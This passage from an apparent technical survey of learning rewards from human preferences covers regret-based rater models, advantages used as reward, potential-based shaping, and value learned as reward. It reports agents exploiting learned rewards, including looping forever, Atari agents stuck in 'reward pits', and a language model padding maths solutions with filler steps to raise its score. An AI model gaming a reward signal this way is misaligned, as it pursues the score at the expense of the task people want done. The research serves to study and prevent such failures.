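The learner has to fit a second function, which takes more data, and it may have trouble separating the effects of r and V on a preference. But unlike a regret-based learner, it never has to solve for the optimal policy while fitting. Marklund and Van Roy tested the method only with a separate number for each state, not with neural networks.

Marklund and Van Roy also collected no human data. The closest evidence comes from the delivery comparisons, where regret matched or beat the expected return model of Knox and colleagues, which is bootstrapped return with correct estimates. But those raters knew the map, so the result provides little evidence about people with false beliefs. Bootstrapped return also doesn't account for where a segment starts, though Marklund and Van Roy say it would be easy to add a term for that.

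Their rater also has fixed beliefs, whereas a real person who saw the robot hit the wall would probably stop believing that the grid wraps around. And they assume the rater sees correctly what happened in the clip. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, drop that assumption. Their proposal, which is only theoretical, is to model what the rater thinks the machine did and apply the feedback to that. For example, if a robot hand only appears to hold a ball, the feedback would apply to holding the ball.

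### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A rater can know the world perfectly and still be wrong about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car will sometimes swerve, a rater who favours that road is teaching the car to take a route where it could go over the edge.

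Their belief-based preference model keeps the regret formula but replaces the optimal policy with the one the rater imagines the agent following after training:

score(σ) = A^belief(s₀, a₀) + A^belief(s₁, a₁) + … + A^belief(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

Each term measures how much better or worse an action is than what the imagined agent would usually do, so it can be positive, unlike an optimal advantage. If the rater imagines a perfect agent, the model is the same as regret. Assmus and colleagues similarly ask the rater only to predict how the policy in the clip would continue, because the rater may not know the optimal policy.

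Dandekar and colleagues define a rater's ideal belief as the one that leads to the best policy that training could produce from the available pairs. With unlimited, error-free comparisons and an agent that can learn any policy, the ideal is to assume perfect behaviour, which is also the assumption behind regret. If the agent is limited, a different belief may be ideal. The definition is a theoretical reference point, and the team doesn't propose calculating the ideal belief in practice.

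They then bound the harm from a wrong belief. Let δ be the gap between the rater's estimate of an action's value and the ideal estimate, at one state:

loss in expected return ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

A gap of 2 reduces the agent's discounted return by at most 20 if γ is 0.9, and by at most 200 if γ is 0.99. The error can make the agent choose one wrong action, which loses at most δ each time. In the worst case the agent faces that choice at every step, and the discounted total is δ(1 + γ + γ² + …). If the rater is wrong at several states, the largest gap replaces δ. A tighter bound weights each gap by how often the agent visits that state, so a mistake about a rarely used road reduces the return only slightly.

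The proof assumes one-step segments, error-free answers and a policy that stores a separate action for each state. A second version allows noisy answers, but neither covers neural networks, in which a mistake about one state can change behaviour in others.

### Testing beliefs about the agent

Dandekar and colleagues tested this in simulation on a 7 by 7 grid with two cliff cells between the start and the goal. The agent sometimes acted at random, and the simulated rater's assumption about how often could be right or wrong. The agent learned by contrastive preference learning, which fits a policy directly to regret-based comparisons. The table shows its average return after training.

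| Rate the rater assumed | Actual rate 0 | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, where the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, assuming a perfect agent was better. The team concludes that assuming perfection is often a mistake, but the harm was fairly small. This assumption worsened the result by about 0.4 when the agent acted randomly 30% of the time and by 1.1 when it did so 50% of the time. Underestimating a perfect agent worsened the result by between 4.4 and 6.2. These numbers favor the ordinary regret model for a team that doesn't know how capable its agent will be.

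The human study tested whether beliefs about an agent affect people's choices. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, both cars drove legally along the same route, but one saved time and the other was more cautious, for example by staying behind a slow car instead of overtaking it. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the team randomly dropped a few more, leaving 46 in each group.

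People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

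This is reasonable evidence that what raters have seen an agent do can change their answers, but it is weaker evidence for the belief-based model, because a video of a crash might make anyone more cautious about driving, whatever they think of this particular car. To check, the team asked participants which skills the car needed to learn and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The group that saw the crashes gave more negative replies, but they had just watched the car crash, so this doesn't show that their opinion of the car caused their later choices. The main analysis used only answers people gave with extremely high confidence. The team didn't test whether the belief-based model predicts choices better than regret, and it didn't train a car on the answers.

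Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limits, or showing them clips of its current behaviour between rounds of comparisons. The clips should be representative, since a team that hid the agent's failures would be manipulating the raters.

### The reply from learning by demonstration

Knox and colleagues defend regret by comparing it with imitation learning, which also assumes near-optimal judgement. They add that treating a demonstration as optimal implies that the person prefers no other segment. Regret-based comparisons fit this idea well, because an optimal segment always has the best possible score.

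The reply shows that regret is no stranger than methods people already use, but it doesn't make the assumption true. Demonstrators are also more likely than raters to discover their mistakes. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around and steers the robot left will hit the wall and have to turn back, while someone who only compares clips may never learn that it doesn't wrap around. Practice like the delivery raters had gives people a chance to correct such mistakes.

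## Using a learned advantage function as if it were reward

If raters judge by regret, an engineer who assumes they judge by partial return will misinterpret their preferences. Knox and colleagues examined the consequences in a follow-up paper published at AAAI in 2024. They asked why systems that assume partial return often work well when the assumption seems to describe people poorly. They concluded that these systems learn optimal advantages instead of rewards, and that advantages can often serve the same purpose, though the results can be very bad when they can't.

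### What the computer learns

The fitting procedure assigns each step a number g so that the sums of g over two segments predict which segment raters will choose. An engineer who assumes partial return calls g the reward, but the name doesn't change the data, the loss, the code or the resulting fit. If raters choose by regret, sums of the optimal advantage A* predict their choices best, so g approaches A*.

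In the earlier corridor, the goal is at cell 3 and every step has a reward of −1. From cell 1 or 2, moving right has an advantage of 0 and moving left has an advantage of −2. Raters who judge by regret will therefore pick moving right over moving left 88% of the time. An engineer who assumes partial return will conclude that the reward for moving right is 2 higher than the reward for moving left, although the true rewards are equal.

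The table compares this mistake with three methods whose assumptions are consistent.

| Method | Assumption about raters | What the computer learns | How the computer gets a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Partial return | Rewards | Reinforcement learning |
| Regret-based reward learning, as in the 2022 study | Regret | Rewards | Reinforcement learning or planning |
| Greedy choice | Regret | Advantages | Picks the action with the highest advantage |
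| The mistake | Partial return, but raters use regret | Advantages, which the engineer treats as rewards | Reinforcement learning |

Greedy choice needs no further training because the best action in each state always has the highest advantage.

### Exact advantages make safe rewards

Suppose the computer has learned A* exactly, and an agent then tries to collect as much of it as possible. Knox and colleagues prove that the agent will still behave optimally:

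1. No advantage is above zero, so no policy can collect a total above zero.
2. Every state has a best action with an advantage of zero, so the agent can collect exactly zero by always taking one.
3. The optimal value of every state, measured in this new reward, is therefore zero.
4. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the optimal value of the next state. The second part is zero, so the value of the action is simply its advantage.
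5. The agent picks the action with the highest advantage, which is also the best action under the true rewards.

The same argument works for any reward function whose maximum is zero in every state.

It also makes the discount factor irrelevant, because a future value of zero is still zero when multiplied by γ. In an earlier example, a machine could take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait one step for a reward of 2. Suppose the rater's γ is 0.9, so waiting is better.

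| What the agent collects | Value of taking 1 now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, with γ set to 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Rewards, with γ set to 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Advantages, with any γ | −0.8 | 0 |

An engineer who has the true rewards but sets γ to 0.4 will get an agent that takes the reward of 1. If the engineer uses advantages as the reward instead, the agent waits whatever γ the engineer chooses, because the advantages already reflect the rater's γ. This is useful when segments are one step long, since the engineer then can't learn which γ to choose from comparisons by partial return.

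The proof requires raters to subtract the full value of the state where a segment starts, but the delivery raters gave that value only about half the required weight. If raters count the reward they expect after a segment but don't subtract the reward they expected at its start, some of that anticipated reward ends up in the learned function, which is a different and more dangerous problem.

### The link to reward shaping

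Engineers sometimes add rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily change what the agent should do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 at its goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 each time. The bicycle can collect more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal.

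This happened in a 1998 experiment that Klassen cites. Researchers rewarded an agent for riding toward a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell's solution was potential-based shaping, which charges as much for going back as it pays for going forward. If Φ(s) is the number the designer assigns to a state, called its potential, then:

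shaped reward = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state. If the potentials along the bicycle's route are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting, each step forward adds 3 to the reward and each step back subtracts 3. These changes cancel whenever the bicycle returns to where it was.

Klassen's version of the proof starts from the equation that defines the best actions:

Q*(s,a) = average of [r + γ max Q*(s′,a′)]

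The average is over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and leaves their order unchanged. (When γ is 1, the proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end of the task.)

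Now let the potential be the optimal value V*. The shaped reward becomes r + γV*(s′) − V*(s). Its average over the possible next states is Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is the optimal advantage. In the corridor, nothing is random, so the two are equal at every step:

| Step | Reward | Change in V* | Shaped reward, equal to A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from cell 1 to cell 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Left, from cell 2 to cell 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

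Ng and colleagues considered V* an especially good potential because it makes every optimal value zero, which leaves the agent with little to learn. But a designer who already knew V* would hardly need to train an agent. In their grid experiments, Ng and colleagues estimated V* from the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 because an attempted move succeeded about 80% of the time. Raters who judge by regret provide V* from their own understanding of the task, without being asked for it.

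### A constant that stops the agent from finishing

A limited number of comparisons gives only an estimate of A*. Some errors in the estimate put the actions in a state in the wrong order, which does equal harm whether the agent acts greedily on the estimate or uses it as reward. Other errors keep the order but make all the values in a state too high or too low. These don't affect greedy choices, but they can make an agent that uses the estimate as reward perform very badly.

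The second kind of error is hard to avoid because comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal a constant added to every step. Suppose the computer has learned the corridor's advantages perfectly except for a constant c. The reward is then c for moving right and c − 2 for moving left, so going right and then left earns 2c − 2.

| c | Right | Left | Right, then left | Agent that treats the numbers as reward | Greedy agent |
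|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Goes to the goal | Goes to the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Goes to the goal | Goes to the goal |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | Goes back and forth forever | Goes to the goal |

For any c above 1, the agent never finishes the task. When c is 1.5, for example, stepping into the goal earns 1.5 and ends the task, whereas going back and forth earns another 1 each time.

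The true rewards have the same limit. A loop ends where it started, so without discounting the V* terms cancel and the advantages add up to the loop's true reward, which in the corridor is −1 per step. Adding more than 1 to every step gives loops a positive total whether the engineer starts from advantages or from true rewards, so mistaking advantages for rewards doesn't create this weakness. But an engineer who knew that the numbers were advantages could avoid it by choosing the action with the highest advantage in each state. This wouldn't work with true rewards, because left and right both have a reward of −1.

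A negative constant can make an agent end the task too soon. Suppose there is a pit to the left of cell 0, and falling in ends the task with a reward of −10. V* at cell 0 is −3, so falling in has an advantage of −7. If c is −4 and is added to the advantage of each step, the three steps to the goal total −12 and the fall totals −11, so the agent chooses the pit.

Discounting reduces the problem. For an agent in cell 2 of the corridor with c at 1.5, finishing is worth 1.5. If the engineer trains the agent with γ at 0.9, going back and forth forever is worth about 4.5, so it still won't finish. With γ at 0.5, going back and forth is worth only about 0.3, so the agent enters the goal. With γ at 0, the agent counts only the reward for the next step, so it behaves exactly like the greedy agent.

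### Setting each state's maximum to zero

Knox and colleagues tested these ideas on small, randomly generated versions of the delivery map, with simulated raters who judged by regret. As in the 2022 study, they scored random moves as 0 and the best policy as 1. When averaging, they counted any score below −1 as −1, because a policy that never finishes can score −10,000, which would dominate the average.

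The proof above implies that treating a learned advantage function as reward is harmless if its highest value in every state is zero. To test this, the team subtracted the highest learned advantage in each state from all the learned advantages in that state. On 90 small grids of three to ten cells, greedy choice and reinforcement learning then performed identically. The proof gives good reason to expect the same result on larger grids.

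Even so, Knox and colleagues advise against this adjustment. If raters judge by regret, choosing greedily is simpler and gives the same policy. If they judge by partial return, the adjustment can change which policy is best. In the earlier choice between an exit with a penalty of 4 and a two-step detour with a penalty of 3 per step, the exit is better. But subtracting the highest reward in each state leaves the exit at −1 and each step of the detour at 0, so the machine takes the detour.

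### Including what happens after the end

When a segment reaches the end of the task early, the engineer can also fill the remaining steps with transitions from an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every step has a reward of zero. This remedy doesn't require the engineer to decide how raters judge, and the zeros give the learner a fixed point for measuring the other numbers.

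Suppose one three-step segment goes from cell 2 into the goal and then spends two steps in the absorbing state. Another goes from cell 0 to the goal in three steps. Both have zero regret, so a rater picks each half the time. If the learner has added 1.5 to every advantage outside the absorbing state, the first segment scores 1.5 and the second scores 4.5, and the preference model wrongly predicts that the rater will pick the second 95% of the time. Fitting the model to the rater's choices now pulls the constant back toward zero.

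The team tested this remedy on 30 grids, using three-step segments of random moves. For comparison, they also trained without the remedy, discarding every segment that ended early and drawing another. The agent that treated advantages as reward did significantly better with the remedy at every training set size except the smallest, 300 comparisons. The greedy agent did about equally well either way, apart from a small difference at 30,000 comparisons (p = 0.04).

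The caption of the published graph reverses these results, attributing the improvement to the greedy agent. This appears to be a labelling mistake. Knox and colleagues write in the main text that the greedy agent was not noticeably affected, and in an appendix that the other agent did poorly without the extra transitions. Their theory also predicts that the greedy agent would be unaffected, since a constant can't change which action has the highest advantage. On a conference poster, they warn that an agent that treats advantages as reward can do "catastrophically" badly when the maximum advantage in each state isn't zero, and present the absorbing state as a way to lessen the problem.

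The extra transitions only partly solve the problem. They moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero, especially with more data, but not all the way. They also help only if some segments reach the end of the task, which randomly generated segments may rarely do.

An engineer can also remove episode endings. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, but for a different reason. They wanted human feedback to be the only guidance, and an episode that stops when a robot falls over gives the agent a clue that falling is bad. They replaced the robots' early endings with penalties for leaving the allowed range, and in Atari games they hid lost lives and the ends of episodes from the agent. This also protected their system from the effects of an unwanted constant in the learned reward. Their good results are therefore weak evidence that partial return is safe in tasks where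 the agent can choose when to finish.

### Predicting failures from loops

Knox and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which method would do better. They proposed looking at all the loops in a task, meaning segments that start and end in the same state, and finding the one with the highest total of learned advantages. If that total is positive, an agent that treats the numbers as reward will go round the loop forever. If it is negative, the agent will finish, because going on forever would cost it an unlimited amount. Whether this is a mistake depends on the task:

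| Highest loop total | The best policy finishes | The best policy never finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Greedy choice does at least as well | Treating advantages as reward does at least as well |
| Negative | Treating advantages as reward does at least as well | Greedy choice does at least as well |

The published table reverses the two methods in every cell, which contradicts the explanation Knox and colleagues give beside it. The table here follows their explanation.

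The team checked the prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 tiny grids. On a third of the grids, the best policy was to go on forever. They trained on each grid with 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, with segments of one or two steps, and with or without noise in the answers. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, 73 of them in the predicted direction. In the other two, both policies were near-optimal and their scores differed by less than 0.1.

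The mistake made no difference to performance in 93% of the runs, and loops explain nearly all the rest. This supports the account of how the failures happen, but we can't infer from the 93% how common they are elsewhere, because the grids had at most ten cells. The team also appears to have formed its hypothesis by studying the same 90 grids, rather than testing it on fresh data. An engineer would struggle to use the prediction on a large task, where the best loop would be hard to find. Knox and colleagues also don't know what determines whether that loop's total is positive or negative, and they recommend caution for that reason.

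### Faster training that greedy choice makes unnecessary

If advantages are well-shaped rewards, an agent should learn from them quickly. Knox and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. They first learned advantages from 100,000 error-free comparisons on each of 100 grids. Q-learning then improved significantly faster with the learned advantages as its reward than with the true rewards.

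*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) helps explain the speed. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that receives the original rewards but starts with its value estimates set to the potentials. When the potential is V*, the agent effectively starts with the correct value of every state and only has to learn which actions are worth less than that.

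The size of the speed-up is less certain. The team tuned Q-learning's settings on ten learned advantage functions that they knew could produce optimal behaviour, then used the same settings with the true rewards. Tuning separately for the true rewards might have reduced the speed-up.

The greedy agent did better than every version of Q-learning because it could follow the learned advantages from the start. Running reinforcement learning on advantages takes computing time and many poor attempts at the task to recover a policy that was already available. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Knox and colleagues advise against using advantages as reward, but add that it is less harmful than they expected if the engineer deals with the problem of endings.

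### A different reading of language-model training

Knox and colleagues used the same reasoning to reinterpret how companies fine-tune language models. Developers usually fit a reward model that scores each response, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Knox and colleagues list InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Llama 2 as examples.

A conversation usually has several turns. The state is everything the user and the language model have written so far, and the action is the model's next response. If the scores were rewards, developers would usually train the model to maximise their sum over the conversation. Instead, they treat each response as a separate task with no future, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0 between turns. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained decision.

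(Developers also use a discount factor within a response, which the model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time. Lambert reports that nearly all of them set this one to 1, because the score is for the whole response and there is no good reason to give some tokens less weight.)

If raters judge by regret, ignoring later turns makes sense because the scores are advantages, which already take later turns into account. Choosing the response with the highest score is then the right policy. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes but doesn't say how. One response guesses at a fix, which has a small chance of helping and is worth 1 on average, and the user then leaves. The other asks for the error message, which is worth nothing in itself but leads to a fix worth 3.

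| Response | Reward now | Best total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at a fix | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Ask for the error message | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Raters who judge by partial return prefer the guess 73% of the time, and training with γ at 0 would produce a model that guesses. Raters who judge by regret prefer the question 88% of the time, and the same training would produce a model that asks.

The usual method is also safe from the constant that trapped the agent in the corridor. Many training algorithms compare a response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt. Two responses with scores of 3 and 1, for example, count as 1 above and 1 below their average. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither number. (Developers call these differences advantages too, but they measure a response against what the model currently writes, not against the best possible response.)

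A team that added up the scores over a conversation would lose this protection. When raters only compare responses to the same prompt, you can't tell from their answers whether a constant has been added to every score for that prompt. If typical scores happened to be positive, the model could increase its total by prolonging the conversation, even if the user already had what they needed.

Knox and colleagues present the new reading as a hypothesis, and the success of existing language models can't confirm it, because both readings lead to the same code and therefore the same results. The human evidence for regret comes from small grid games, not from people comparing text. The strongest argument for the new reading is that it removes the need to explain why developers ignore later turns.

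The two readings lead to different methods when raters compare multi-turn stretches of conversation. With γ at 0, the partial return model would ignore everything after the first response, which makes little sense. The regret model adds up the advantages of all the responses, and the trained model can still choose each response by its own advantage. Lambert expects discounting to matter again as language models take sequences of actions, such as running code or browsing the web, so this difference may become more important.

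*SWEET-RL* (2025) uses a learned advantage function to train a language model that works with a simulated user for up to ten rounds to write a short program or design a web page. The method fits an advantage for each turn to pairs of whole conversations, applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the summed advantages. It then samples 16 responses at each turn, ranks them by advantage, and trains the model to favour the higher-ranked ones. On the programming task, the model succeeded 40.4% of the time, compared with 34.4% for a method that trained on whole conversations without scoring each turn, and 22.4% before training.

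This shows that learning advantages from long segments and using them one turn at a time can work. The better conversation in each pair was the one whose final program or web page earned a higher automatic score, so the result isn't evidence about how people judge. Part of the improvement may come from letting the advantage function use the reference solution during training.

A team might instead want a true reward function for whole conversations. Knox and colleagues note that such a function could still be useful if users began to respond differently, and would let a model learn from long-term results. But the computation needed to calculate regret while the rewards are still changing would be a serious obstacle in a task as complicated as conversation.

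Knox and colleagues end by warning readers not to conclude that partial return is safe to rely on. They think it is rarely an accurate description of how people compare segments, and even with the absorbing state included, the learned function often has an arbitrary bias toward finishing or continuing. They consider the warning especially important because RLHF was the main safeguard for language models when they wrote. It applies more to agents that decide when a task is done than to models that treat each response separately.

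## When anticipated reward is learned as reward

A rater may favour a clip because of what they expect to happen after it. A reward-learning algorithm that doesn't account for this can assign reward to a state just because it leads somewhere good. An agent trained on those rewards may stay in the state before the goal instead of reaching it.

Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating means as ends. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health. A terminal goal is something Alice wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something she wants because it leads to a terminal goal. A learned reward function "conflates" reward and value when the reward it gives a state reflects both the state itself and the future a rater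 expects from it.

### How a value function gets learned as reward

Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and raters compare one-step clips that start in the same state. They judge by bootstrapped return with correct expectations, while the computer assumes partial return. Writing r̂ for the learned reward, the two scores for a clip from s₀ to s₁ are:

rater's score = r(s₀) + V*(s₁)

computer's score = r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁)

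Both clips in a comparison start in s₀, so the first term cancels. The rater's choice depends only on the difference in V* between the two end states, and the computer's prediction depends only on the difference in r̂ between them. With unlimited data, the computer fits the choices best by making the two differences equal. If some comparisons link state A to state B and others link B to C, they also determine the difference between A and C. Marklund and colleagues prove that when such chains link every state, r̂ equals V* plus a constant.

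The proof holds whatever the rater expects, so a rater with false beliefs would teach the computer a false value function. Raters who judge by regret would cause the same problem if nothing is random, because they subtract the same starting value for both clips.

### The three-state example

Marklund and colleagues show the consequences in a never-ending task with three states. Their result covers a range of values, but in this example the reward at the goal, M, is 20, and the chance of leaving the common state, ε, is 0.01.

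| State | What the agent can do | True reward | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | Stay, or try to move on, which works 1% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | Stay, or move on to the goal | −1 | 18.63 |
| Goal | Only return to the common state | 20 | 19.81 |

Total reward in an endless task can be infinite, so performance is measured by average reward per step. V* is how much more reward the agent can expect starting from a given state than it would get by earning the best average reward at every step. The table sets V* to zero at the common state because only differences in V* between states matter.

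The best policy always moves on. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy goes to the stepping stone and stays there, earning an average of −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues call this severe misalignment because no policy can do worse.

Now suppose the learned function is correct except that it gives the stepping stone a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under that function, the truly optimal policy earns 21 per round trip, or about 0.21 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1 per step. Any learned reward above about 0.2 for the stepping stone has this effect. That is only 1% of the reward at the goal, but it is enough because an agent can spend nearly all its time on the stepping stone and at most about 1% of its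 time at the goal.

If the computer learns V* itself as the reward, staying earns 18.63 per step and the best policy earns only 0.38. Yet the raters do not favour staying. When they compare two clips that start on the stepping stone, they pick the one that moves to the goal 77% of the time, and the learned function also ranks the goal highest. An agent that moved to the best available next state would behave correctly, but an agent that adds up the values over time will stay, because it can collect 18.63 repeatedly. Discounting would prevent this only if it were extreme, with γ below about 0.06.

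### How much conflation is enough

To measure how far a learned function has drifted from reward toward value, Marklund and colleagues define a degree of conflation, β, between 0 and 1:

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

The positive constant c allows for differences in scale, and k allows for a constant added to every reward. Neither changes which policy is best in an endless task. At β = 1, the agent collects only value.

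With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.06. A larger reward at the goal makes the problem worse because it also raises the value of the stepping stone. With a goal reward of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.011.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state task. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under the learned function has a true average of −1.

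Another theorem combines this with the result about learning. If raters judge one-step clips by bootstrapped return, and the comparisons link all the states, the trained agent gets stuck whenever:

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

If ε is 0.01, any reward above about 1.01 at the goal is enough. Even if the agent leaves the common state half the time, a reward above 2.33 is enough.

The researchers expect similar failures in other environments with two properties:

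- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have high value and are easy to visit often, but their own reward is well below average.

### Why advantages are safer than values

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that an agent can safely use exact advantages as reward. Both functions contain V*, but the advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent is leaving. In an endless task it also subtracts the best average reward, r*:

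A*(s,a) = r(s) − r* + average V*(s′) − V*(s)

When the agent stays on the stepping stone, s and s′ are the same state, so the two values cancel and the agent gets −1 − 0.19 = −1.19 per step. The same cancellation happens around any loop, as it does in potential-based shaping. A function that adds V* without subtracting anything adds it again at every visit.

| Average per step | True reward | Value used as reward | Advantage used as reward |
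|---|---|---|---|
| Always moving on | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Staying on the stepping stone | −1 | 18.63 | −1.19 |

The two mistakes also need different remedies. The added constant that Knox and colleagues warn about is harmless when every episode has the same length. It also makes no difference in the three-state task, but using value as reward still fails there.

### Which of the two a real system learns

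What is learned depends on the reward function's inputs and on which clips raters compare. Advantages differ between actions in the same state, so a function of the state alone can't represent them. Even if the function also takes the action as input, the comparisons may not be enough to identify them. The table shows what an algorithm that assumes raters judge by partial return would learn, up to a constant, from unlimited one-step comparisons in a deterministic environment.

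| Input to the reward function | Clips start in | Raters judge by regret | Raters judge by bootstrapped return, with correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The same state | V* | V* |
| State and action | The same state | A* plus any number for each state | A* plus any number for each state |
| State and action | Different states | A* | Q* |

In the middle row, the answers show only how the actions in each state compare with one another. Both A* and Q*, which is A* plus the value of the state, fit these answers perfectly. Comparing clips that start in different states distinguishes the two, but the result is safe to use as reward only if raters subtract the value of the starting state.

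The delivery raters subtracted only part of the value, leaving about 0.41 of it (0.94 − 0.53) uncancelled. If people judged one-step clips of the three-state task that way, staying on the stepping stone would earn about 6.6 per step under the learned function, and the best policy would earn about 0.34. The agent would move on only if the uncancelled part were below about 0.065. People may judge differently in another task, but this suggests that judging roughly by regret isn't enough to make the learned function safe.

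Real systems don't match any row exactly. Christiano and colleagues gave their robot reward functions both the observation and the action, but their Atari reward functions received only the last four observations. The Atari functions are therefore more likely to learn something close to value. However, several frames in a row show movement, so the functions could partly reward progress instead of position.

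Their clips were also longer than one step and usually started in different states. A rater who judges by bootstrapped return adds the rewards from every step but the value of the end state only once, so learning from longer clips should yield a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say this mixture also causes severe misalignment, but their proof about learning covers only one-step clips.

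### What happened in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using recordings of an expert player as well as comparisons. Normally the system collected new comparisons as the agent learned. To test the finished reward functions, the team froze them and trained agents on them from scratch.

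In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents trained with continuing feedback. They found loopholes that raised the learned reward while their game scores collapsed.

The paper's text doesn't describe the loopholes, but the team published videos of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues report that the learned reward is high as the agent climbs the ladder, and that the agent then stays at the top instead of continuing. In Private Eye, the agent moves left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding. Sometimes it jumps at the suspect and misses. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a separate error, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

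These agents behaved much like the one on the stepping stone, but human expectations probably weren't the cause. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward function from the best of several runs, and they had only one run per game with human raters, so the frozen functions seem to come from simulated raters that compared clips by game score and anticipated nothing. Ibarz and colleagues instead attribute the behavior to learned rewards being less accurate over short stretches than long ones, which let agents exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. In some runs, the system also automatically ranked the expert's clips above those of an agent that had so far only learned to imitate the expert. This ranking could have given credit to states on the way to a goal.

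In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) credits the ladder case to Christiano and colleagues and attributes it to human choices. Neither claim matches the 2018 paper.

The same study's experiments with human raters are better evidence of conflation. The team told contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they seem to have rewarded means as well as ends:

- In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes found it worthwhile to drop the ball and collect an easy hit after the restart.
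- In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score ignores, and the agent became passive.
- They favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This created what the team called "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

Human feedback did clearly worse than simulated feedback in those three games and better only in Beamrider, where the team suspects that rewarding progress helped. Human raters also mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons, which accounts for some of the difference in Montezuma's Revenge.

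Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the feedback, and concluded that continuing to ask people is an effective safeguard in Atari games. But the reward pits appeared while people were still giving feedback. The learning theorem assumes unlimited data, so more comparisons won't help if raters keep crediting an intermediate step with the reward they expect later. Continued feedback helps if raters notice that the agent is stuck and change their answers.

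### A parallel in mathematical reasoning

Language models can develop a similar problem when developers reward each step of a solution. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes training a language model on maths problems using a second model that scored each step for correctness. Rewarding the language model for the sum of these scores taught it to pad its solutions with needless steps, some just a word or an emoji. One answer to a question about a number sequence earned 146.42, although its useful steps scored less than 1 each. The language model also solved fewer problems than one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

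One of the team's remedies was to use the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward. The intermediate scores then cancel in the sum, so padding can't increase the total without limit. Another was to subtract a threshold from each score and cap the result at zero. Both made training more stable. The step scores came from automatic labels rather than human comparisons, so these results are evidence about summing progress scores and not about how people judge.

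Changing how step scores count can also cause the opposite problem. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one adjustment to the scores penalised solutions with more steps, and the model eventually wrote everything as a single, extremely long step.

### Hypothetical cases and untested assumptions

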